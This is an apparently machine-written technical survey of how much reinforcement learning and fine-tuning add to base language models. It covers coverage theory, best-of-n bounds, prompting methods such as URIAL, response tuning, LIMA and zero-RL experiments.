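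The last column matters because reinforcement learning samples a limited number of responses per prompt. If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K samples is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *TailSFT* (2026) explains that a prompt contributes no gradient if every response to it earns zero. The OLMo 2 1B settings use 48 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. At p = 0.1, about 39 of the 48 prompts produce at least one success in the first step. At p = one in a million, a single success occurs about once in 1,300 steps. The same run could therefore transform one behaviour within ten steps and never affect a much rarer one.

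RLHF is more forgiving than this because a reward model gives graded scores. It can score the least bad of 16 poor responses above the others, and training can start from there.

The arithmetic may also help explain why InstructGPT struggled with prompts that combined several constraints. If a model meets each of three independent constraints one time in 20, it meets all three once in 8,000 attempts.

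### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling shows how much a small departure from the starting model can improve its responses. It draws n responses from the starting model, scores them and keeps the best, without any training. If there are no ties, its win rate over a single sample is n/(n + 1). This is because, if we draw n + 1 responses and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

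Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Researchers had long used this upper bound as the actual value. For example, if a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each response is very unlikely, as with most long answers.

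For n = 16, the bound is about 1.84 nats and the win rate is 94%. Over a 100-token response, the bound averages less than 0.02 nats per token. The two models would therefore look similar token by token, even though a judge would nearly always prefer one of them.

A high win rate, such as InstructGPT's 85% over GPT-3, doesn't necessarily require a large change to the model. Picking the best of six responses from the original model would win 86% of the time, with a KL divergence from that model of no more than 0.96 nats. But this assumes a judge who ranks responses perfectly consistently, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A model has to be better by a wider margin to win 85% of noisy comparisons, so InstructGPT probably moved further from GPT-3 than this, and the calculation doesn't show that its change was small.

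### How much information people supplied

A ranking of K responses is one of K! possible orders, so it holds at most log2(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings, each of four to nine responses, therefore held at most about 150,000 to 610,000 bits, or 19 to 77 kilobytes. Splitting them into as many as 1.2 million pairs adds no information, because each ranking already determines the order of every pair in it. Disagreement among the contractors reduces the useful information further.

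Longer training doesn't raise this ceiling. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model can lose some of the information in the human labels but can't add to it, and neither can sampling from the policy. InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes reused the same rankings. The other knowledge the reward model contributed came from its own pretraining.

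Reinforcement learning often beats training directly on the preferences, which is surprising if it adds no information. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods should reach the same policy under ideal conditions, provided the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. They then tested several explanations for the gap on a summarisation task. The best supported was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A modest number of labels can train a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that some simple reward model would rate best. This is a plausible mechanism for the efficient-teacher explanation, and it doesn't assume that the labels contain more information than they do.

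RLVR supplies similarly small amounts of information. Thinking Machines counted one bit per episode, so its run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA it trained had about 3 million trainable parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned long mathematical reasoning, trained on 5.3 million episodes, or about 660 kilobytes at one bit per episode.

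A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, each reward carries 0.47 bits on average, and at one in a million it carries about 0.00002. A weak starting model therefore produces fewer good responses and gets less information from each reward.

Whether 150,000 bits is a lot depends on what the model has to learn. Picking out a behaviour with probability 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. If answering requests is a single habit that applies to every prompt, InstructGPT's labels contained far more bits than needed to select it. If each prompt needed its own 3.3 bits, even 610,000 bits would cover only about 180,000 prompts, and the model would have learned nothing about any others. So a small amount of feedback is enough only if what the model learns from one prompt carries over to the rest. The bit count is good evidence that pretraining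 supplied most of what InstructGPT could do, but it doesn't measure how much of the habit of answering was already in place.

### What the coverage theorems add

Theorists call a model's tendency to produce good responses its coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of a best response. A lower average means better coverage, and a few prompts with very small p can dominate it. If p is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the average is about 10,000.

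In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how much feedback a model needs in a simplified setting with one correct response per prompt. Raising the probability of that response from α to 1 − ε takes roughly (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks, where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. For a target of 99%, the numerator is 110 if α is 0.1 and about a million if α is one in a million. Most of the 110 comes from raising an already likely response to 99%, whereas nearly all of the million comes from searching for the correct response. On prompts where the model does no better than random guessing, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

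Poor coverage can increase the number of samples needed without increasing the number of labels, however. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) compares online DPO, which collects preferences on the current policy's own responses, with XPO, which adds a bonus for exploring. In the worst case, online DPO needs more labels as coverage gets worse. XPO doesn't, but no method can avoid needing more samples, because it still has to sample good responses. A low label count is therefore weaker evidence of good coverage than a low sample count. PPO has no exploration bonus, so InstructGPT's success within 256,000 episodes suggests that its starting model already produced good responses fairly often. That model had already been through SFT, though, so this may be partly due to SFT rather than pretraining.

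Coverage also changes during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that online DPO can benefit from this. When batches are large enough, each update makes good responses more common, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of preferences needed grows with coverage times ln(1/ε), compared with coverage times 1/ε² for a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model. At ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The theorem leaves out constants that could shrink this gap, but the result is a strong argument that a model learns more efficiently from feedback on its current responses than from feedback collected in advance.

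*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that RLHF can succeed with good coverage of policies near the starting model, while its guarantee for DPO on a fixed dataset needs good coverage everywhere. The KL penalty also helps because it rules out policies far from the starting model. According to *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), earlier theory made little use of this and obtained sample counts that grow as 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the count grows only as 1/ε for fixed datasets with adequate coverage.

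However, good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee fast learning. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet the number of steps needed by REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, grows exponentially as the target gets stricter. Average reward rises at first because probability shifts to decent but suboptimal responses, but the best response becomes so rare that it barely affects the gradient. A KL penalty tied to the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much.

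Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset its reference point to the latest policy. If each round comes close enough to its own optimum, the shortfall in reward after T rounds is at most β · log(2C)/T, where C is the starting model's average of 1/p. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of C, but their bound on the number of samples for the PPO-like method they analyse grows in proportion to C. The table above shows the same split between distance and search. The bad case is artificial, but it shows that two methods can learn at very different speeds from the same base model.

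Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss suggests. But in their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the prediction loss kept falling. The theory assumes that the training data already contain good responses to the task, so it can't show whether ordinary text is enough or whether the corpus needs instruction data.

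### Neural networks are not tables of probabilities

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, as if the model were a table with one row per prompt. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding good answers to English prompts can also make good answers to French prompts more likely. Successes on some prompts may therefore improve the model's answers to a prompt on which it has never succeeded.

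Most of the coverage theorems allow for some sharing. They assume that the model's internal features stay fixed and that training adjusts only how the model weighs them. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models works roughly this way, but a long run may change the features themselves. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The result requires prompts varied enough to cover the features that matter, which fits the poor results from FLAN's million examples, drawn from a narrow range of tasks.

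Repeated updates can also reach responses that were once extremely rare. Suppose a solution takes two steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. Finding both at once takes a million samples on average. If the trainer rewards the first step alone, the model can find it after about 1,000 samples, learn to take it every time, and then find the second after about 1,000 more. In an experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, a model rewarded only for complete answers still almost never succeeded on prompts where it had almost never succeeded at the start, but it improved when each token was checked.

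Easier problems can play the same role as partial rewards. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), Huang, Wen and colleagues analyse a small transformer and find that progress on short problems makes slightly longer ones learnable. They also trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models progressed steadily from easy problems to hard ones when the gaps between lengths were small, but large gaps stalled progress on the harder problems for long periods, sometimes permanently.

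So a response's starting probability doesn't strictly limit what reinforcement learning can reach. In practice, though, training can lose solutions as well as find them. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR with a fixed number of attempts per question. Across the benchmarks, the models lost all their correct solutions on more questions than they gained a first one on.

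## Instruction following without reinforcement learning

If a base model already gives good responses a fair probability, methods that use far fewer resources than RLHF should be enough to elicit them. Researchers have tried sampling rules, prompts, and several reduced forms of SFT. Most of these experiments test how well the model answers requests, with a language model as the judge, and only a few test whether it follows exact constraints.

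### Changing only how the model samples

The simplest method leaves the weights and the prompt alone and changes only how the model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. They always took the most likely token, after a penalty on repetition. With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, while Mistral's official chat version scored 8.06. Temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, strongly affected the base model's score but hardly affected the chat model's. The poor reputation of base models therefore comes partly from the settings people run them with.

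Hewitt and colleagues went further and wrote an adapter by hand for Llama-2-7B. At each step it gives every token w a score r(w), based on a few fixed rules, and samples from

p(w) ∝ p_base(w) · exp(r(w))

The adapter steadily raises the score for ending the response from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens, by which point it has multiplied the relative probability of stopping by about 3.3 million. It subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already in the response, which cuts that token's relative probability to 22% of what it was. It also changes the scores of 15 tokens by a fixed amount each. For example, it subtracts 4 from the opening angle bracket because the base model tends to repeat the template's markers, and it lowers "I" and "should" because the base model uses them to begin needless refusals.

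None of these rules depends on the instruction, so any match between request and response has to come from the base model. Hewitt and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare Llama-2-7B with the same model after SFT on about 1,000 varied examples. The base model won 2.4% of the time on its own and 24.4% with the adapter. On the log-odds scale used above for InstructGPT, the adapter closes about 70% of the gap to the fine-tuned model. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the fixed changes.

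This shows that a model can answer requests without complicated changes and without any change to its weights. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers. The fine-tuned model still won three times out of four, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of their three printed sample responses to be really good. They also tuned the rules on a validation set, so people supplied some of the information that would otherwise have come from training. The 2.4% probably understates the base model's ability, because it was measured by always choosing the most likely token with no repetition penalty, and base models easily get stuck in loops that way.

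### Prompts

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic to make language models act as an assistant using only a prompt. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, which were placed before the user's request in models of up to 52B parameters. On roughly 200 pairs of responses written by the team, the prompt made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one, and the benefit grew with model size. On Python problems, the prompt made small models worse but helped the 13B and 52B models.

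Contractors also compared the prompted models in live conversation. They preferred the full set of conversations to a prompt with only one. The contractors did not compare prompted models with unprompted ones, because unprompted models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. For example, a prompted model imitates an assistant in a text, so it may wrongly imply that it can book a flight.

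In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues shortened the prompt to 1,011 tokens. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three questions with example answers before every request. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 others, all on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | Average with a bare template | Average with URIAL | Average of a tuned version |
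|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

The safety scores inflate these gains, because one of the three examples shows the model how to refuse a harmful request. But Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the RLHF version's 4.10. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, as ordinary examples with plain answers brought Llama-2-7B's average to only 3.18. Lin and colleagues had rewritten theirs to sound like ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. The GPT-based judge, made by the same company as ChatGPT, might score that style higher, though people's choices between pairs of responses agreed with its judgements 87.8% of the time.

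Zhao and colleagues then tested URIAL on more base models, and it did much worse on the newer ones. For Llama-2-70B, the average MT-Bench scores were nearly equal, at 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 for the official tuned version. For Llama-3-70B they were 6.40 and 8.74, and for GPT-4 they were 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the gap came from the second turn. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and only 5.04 on the second, probably because URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange. Adding a second exchange to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73.

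Adding more examples to the prompt didn't close the gap either, and gains flattened after 10 to 30 examples. Adding three examples selected by a search to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version, but the search used MT-Bench itself to choose them. On AlpacaEval 2, the same prompt raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

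So a prompt can get decent single answers from a base model, but recent post-training evidently adds something that a prompt doesn't. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning specifically, because the official versions combine several kinds of training. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data already provides some of it. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 the same single-turn examples either as a prompt or as SFT data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on the first turn. On the second turn, more examples helped the fine-tuned model and hurt the prompted one.

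### Training on a single task

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs the variety of requests in ordinary SFT data to learn to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on one narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem for a given title or solving school mathematics problems, and then gave the models general requests.

For most of these tasks, a model trained on only that task still wrote fairly normal biographies and recipes when asked, with small traces of its training. The mathematics model, for instance, often ended an unrelated answer with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how its training examples marked the solution. It kept closely to the mathematical style only when the request resembled a mathematics problem.

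The exception was a model trained to write out chess games from the two players' ratings, which responded to almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the first tokens extremely predictable. The failure shows that not all fine-tuning produces instruction following.

These results show that instruction following doesn't require training on examples of every kind of request, or even on responses in a suitable style. Fine-tuning may still teach a general habit of doing what the prompt asks, since each poem came with a request for it.

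### Training on responses without their instructions

Response tuning removes that possibility. Hewitt and colleagues took the 1,030 varied examples they had used for ordinary SFT and replaced every instruction with an empty string. Training could then teach the model what good responses look like but not which response belongs to which request.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
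|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 1,030 varied responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

The opponent in each column is the same base model after ordinary SFT, so a 50% win rate would mean that leaving out the instructions made no difference. The models must have learned to match responses to requests in pretraining, which agrees with the earlier finding that base models already rank a fitting response above a random one. Slightly under 10% of the responses began by restating the request, which could have revealed the missing instructions, but OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of the time after the researchers removed most of the restatements. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the template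 with meaningless labels didn't change the conclusions either.

An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently found the same thing in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, using newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2, and human judges. On average across three datasets, people accepted 90% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2-9B and 84% of those from the 2B version. The untuned models rarely produced a valid response.

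Their safety experiment is perhaps the best evidence that the models understand requests before tuning. They added between 100 and 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on the full pairs, although they needed more refusals in their training data to do so, and they didn't refuse many more harmless requests. The training data contained no unsafe requests, so the models had to work out from the refusals which requests to refuse.

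Leaving instructions out of the training data hurt performance more when the request was exact. InFoBench breaks a request into separate requirements and counts how many the response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% after ordinary SFT and 69% after response tuning, so the response-tuned model missed about a third more. When a prompt asked for exam questions followed by keywords separated by semicolons, that model put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Training on instruction-response pairs seems to teach a model to follow exact requirements, even if it can answer without that training.

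Prompting shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B URIAL's three example answers without the questions, and it scored 6.83 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 6.95 with the questions and 6.25 with no examples. Pairing the questions with the wrong answers lowered the score to 5.69, because the model picked up the mismatch.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used ordinary SFT to train Meta's 65B LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They trained in batches of 32 and picked a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, so the model they kept had received only about 160 to 310 updates.

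Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI's models had different pretraining. In a fairer comparison, people tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

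Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. It seems unlikely that 30 examples taught the model how conversation works. In separate tests on a 7B model, filtering the training responses for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the model's replies by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as much data of the same kind didn't raise it.

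Zhou and colleagues took all this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which they had proposed in the same paper. If later training mainly selects a format, a few examples should be enough. But a few examples could also be enough if that training teaches new behavior efficiently, which could likewise explain InstructGPT's small compute budget. The response-tuning results are better evidence here, because response tuning omits the instructions and so can't directly teach the model how responses depend on them.

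### Style, substance and the dispute over the hypothesis

Another weakness of the LIMA evidence is that it depends on what judges notice. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet training on this broad data did not improve results on tests of knowledge, coding or problem solving, and some scores fell. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the crowd workers missed many of the errors.

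People often cite this paper against LIMA, and it does undermine the human ratings. Its main finding still fits the hypothesis fairly well, because fine-tuning changed the models' style but not their knowledge. Larger base models helped far more than additional imitation data. However, training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual test greatly improved the score on that test, which is harder for the hypothesis to explain.

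Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the hypothesis more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for one task at a time and scored them on objective tests. Scores roughly followed a power law, P = a · D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. For Llama-3-8B on IFEval, with training data full of explicit constraints, they found a = 31.06 and b = 11.9, which gives a fitted score of about 46 after 100 examples and 64 after 5,000. When the training data had ordinary requests without constraints, b was 21.1, so each tenfold increase in data raised the score by about 12%, compared with 21% for the data with constraints.

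The score keeps improving well beyond the first hundred examples, but slowly. With b = 11.9, doubling the data raises it by only 6%, which a coarse rating by a language model could easily miss. The plateau that Zhou and colleagues reported may therefore be compatible with this steady rise.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured style and reasoning separately. On mathematics problems, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They then trained one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses 84.4% of the time. It is therefore risky to treat win rates, including those for response tuning, as a measure of ability.

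One defence of the superficial alignment hypothesis concerns definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* says critics have exploited the lack of precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities", and it offers a definition based on how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. The vagueness also weakens the case for the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

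The other reply is that better scores after fine-tuning don't prove that the model has gained an ability. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their models without examples in the prompt, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. An and colleagues gave the untuned Llama-3.1-8B eight worked examples on the same mathematics benchmark, and it solved 55.7% of the problems. Raghavendra and colleagues' slightly older model solved fewer after training on 1,000 examples, though their fitted curve reaches about 62% with the full 7,500. The two set-ups differ, but much of the gain seems to have come from teaching the model to do without examples what it could already do with them.

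The hypothesis seems right only in a narrower form than the strong one. A few examples are enough to teach a model to answer instructions in the usual format. With more data, models keep getting better at reasoning and at following constraints, but it isn't clear how much of that improvement is new ability.

### Newer base models and instruction data in pretraining

The prompting and response-tuning experiments all used base models from 2024 or earlier. Later models may do better on these tests if their pretraining or midtraining included instruction data, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their results less surprising.

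OLMo-7B, whose pretraining contained no deliberate instruction data, gained about as much from response tuning as Llama did, so the effect probably doesn't depend on such data. But their similar win rates don't show that instruction data in pretraining makes no difference, because each model was compared with its own fine-tuned version, and such data would have helped both versions. An and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow instructions may come from Stack Exchange threads in ordinary pretraining data, and LIMA drew 400 of its 1,000 examples from the same site.

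Repeating response tuning on a model such as Olmo 3, whose midtraining deliberately included instruction data, would mostly show that the earlier data had worked and would reveal little about what ordinary text can teach. Base models still don't reliably follow instructions without examples, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), so its main test gave them three. Another test asked for a list of 20 random samples from a given distribution. With one example, the base model came close to the target on at least three of five tasks, as did its tuned version.

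### What this implies for RLHF

Most of these methods had to match a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, which is much easier than matching one trained with a full RLHF pipeline. None of them has reproduced the gain that preference training gave Olmo 3 after SFT. They explain why models start answering so early in training, but not why people prefer the finished model to one that merely answers.

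The experiments also don't show that training on feedback is inefficient. If three fixed rules can get a base model to answer, almost any sensible training method should do so quickly, whether or not it could also teach something harder. The early speed of RLHF on ordinary requests is therefore poor evidence for either side's view of reinforcement learning. The experiments do suggest that good answers aren't extremely rare in a base model's output. Reinforcement learning should therefore find some to reward within its first few batches, even without SFT, though exact constraints should take longer.

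## Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models

Researchers have also skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which they call zero training, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Unlike the preference-training runs above, these runs show how fast reinforcement learning works without SFT. But most of them check responses with a program instead of using human feedback, so they measure how quickly a model learns to get mathematics or code right and are only indirect evidence of how quickly it learns to give answers people like.

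### Preference rewards without SFT

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did use a reward model trained on human preferences. They applied GRPO to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using about 7,500 real user prompts. They mainly studied models that reason at length before answering, but they also trained matched models that answer straight away, which amounts to ordinary RLHF without SFT. For comparison, they ran the same training after SFT on responses that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to 6,000 other prompts.

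Each chat score below is the average of scores on three benchmarks that use a language model as judge. One benchmark's scale goes from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative. All the models answer without reasoning first.

| Version | Llama chat | Llama IFBench | Qwen chat | Qwen IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −28.4 | 17.0 | −19.8 | 17.3 |
| Base, then RL | 9.8 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 16.0 |
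| SFT only | 7.1 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.1 | 17.7 | 31.0 | 19.7 |
| Official assistant version | 10.1 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 28.2 |

Without any SFT, Llama's chat score rose by 38 points and almost reached that of its official assistant version. Qwen ended slightly above its official version. Both models also did better than those trained only on Gemini's responses. This is probably the most direct evidence that a base model already gives decent answers often enough for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen them. But the official versions had to do much more than chat, so matching their chat scores doesn't mean matching all the results of their post-training.

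The same run that taught Llama to answer requests did not raise its scores on IFBench, which tests whether a model can meet unfamiliar constraints, and the official versions scored clearly higher. This shows that a model can learn to answer requests without learning to follow constraints. It doesn't rule out teaching constraints through reinforcement learning, because a reward model that scores general quality may barely penalize a missed word limit.

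SFT still helped a great deal. Skipping it cost Llama 22 points on chat after reinforcement learning, but cost Qwen only 7.5.

The quality of the feedback mattered too. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a weaker reward model, reinforcement learning raised the score of the SFT version of Llama from 7.1 to only 8.8, instead of 32.1. If the model had needed only a push in roughly the right direction, its score should have risen further even with the weaker reward model. This favours the explanation that the model learns from feedback, at least for gains made after it can already answer.

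### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

The RL-Zero runs in *Olmo 3* start from its 7B base model. The developers trained separate models for mathematics, code and constraint following, and another on a mix of all three plus general chat. They skipped SFT, but the base model's midtraining had included instruction data and reasoning traces, so these runs don't show what reinforcement learning can do with a model trained only on ordinary text.

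The developers removed training problems that overlapped with the pretraining data, the midtraining data or the tests, to rule out gains from remembering answers. They also dropped any mathematics problem that the base model solved in eight attempts out of eight, which left 13,314.

Each step used 32 problems with eight responses to each, or 256 episodes. Scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose sharply in the first 200 or so steps, then slowly but steadily. Two hundred steps make up a tenth of the 2,000-step schedule and contain 51,200 episodes, a fifth as many as InstructGPT's whole PPO run. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose.

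Rewards rose in all the domains, including constraint following, but rewards on training prompts don't measure whether the model follows constraints it wasn't trained on. Each domain improved less in the mixed run than in a run of its own.

Some of the early speed depends on training settings, and settings that produce faster early gains can lead to a worse final result. The developers later raised the limit on response length from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and stopped dropping responses that exceeded the limit from the training data. The new mathematics run improved more slowly at first but levelled off higher, at about 50% on AIME.

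The starting model seems to matter more. Olmo's 7B run began and ended with scores close to those of DAPO, which used the much larger Qwen2.5 32B and about ten times as many steps. The two runs also used different algorithms and data, so it's unclear how much of the reduction in steps came from midtraining.

Simple plain-text instructions greatly outperformed the usual post-training templates, which contain special tags to mark off the model's reasoning. The tags were unfamiliar to the model because midtraining had left out most such formatting. The developers chose each domain's prompt by checking how often the base model succeeded with it before reinforcement learning, and they stripped special formatting from the test questions. They warn that in some earlier experiments, fixing the template had helped more than reinforcement learning did. Part of what looks like rapid learning may therefore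 be a model adapting to an awkward prompt.

### Ten base models and one recipe

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied nearly the same recipe to ten base models, which makes the effect of the starting model easier to see. They sorted problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder competition problems) into three difficulty levels and trained each model on about 8,000 problems at a suitable level. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. They also tested the models on IFEval, although the training data contained only mathematics.

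| Base model | Mathematics average, before and after RL | IFEval, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 → 18.6 | 13.5 → 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 16.1 → 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 11.5 → 16.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 17.4 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 9.6 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 15.2 → 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 21.3 → 25.9 |
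| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 14.1 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 22.9 → 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 24.6 → 31.2 |

All ten models improved on IFEval, by about six points on average. One plausible reason is that base models often fail to stop, and overlong responses break many constraints. A model that learns to finish a solution would score higher without learning anything about constraints. The gains are small, and all ten models ended far below the 61.7 that *Olmo 3* reports for training on the base mix of SFT data.

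Zeng and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5 base models as good at following instructions before any reinforcement learning, and credit the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. The IFEval scores only partly support this, since Qwen2.5-7B started just five points above Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's initial advantage was probably in answering questions and keeping to a familiar format. The larger Qwen models could use a chat-style prompt that asked for the final answer in a box. Llama, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models needed a plain question-and-answer prompt, because in early trials the more complex prompt led models that were weak at following instructions to write irrelevant text, which destabilised training. Qwen's initial advantage may also be why skipping SFT hurt it less than Llama in the experiments with a preference reward.

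Zeng and colleagues give DeepSeek-Math-7B as an example of a rapid gain. They write that its performance more than tripled after 80 iterations, while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. The averages in their results table show performance rising by a factor of about 2.6. Those 80 iterations involved a lot of training. Each one sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, so the model generated about 655,000 responses, more than double InstructGPT's number of episodes. Each problem in the small dataset was used roughly ten times.

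Reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B-v0.1's score on GSM8K from 21.2% to 75.0%, but Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its responses, many of which ran on until they hit the length limit. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so nothing in it discouraged this. A reward model trained on human preferences would presumably have scored such responses lower.

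Strict format rules also did harm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any response that didn't put its answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly got longer, but its accuracy didn't improve and training collapsed. Base models that can't yet follow a format are penalized even for correct solutions, so the reward no longer separates good reasoning from bad. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, got worse later in training.

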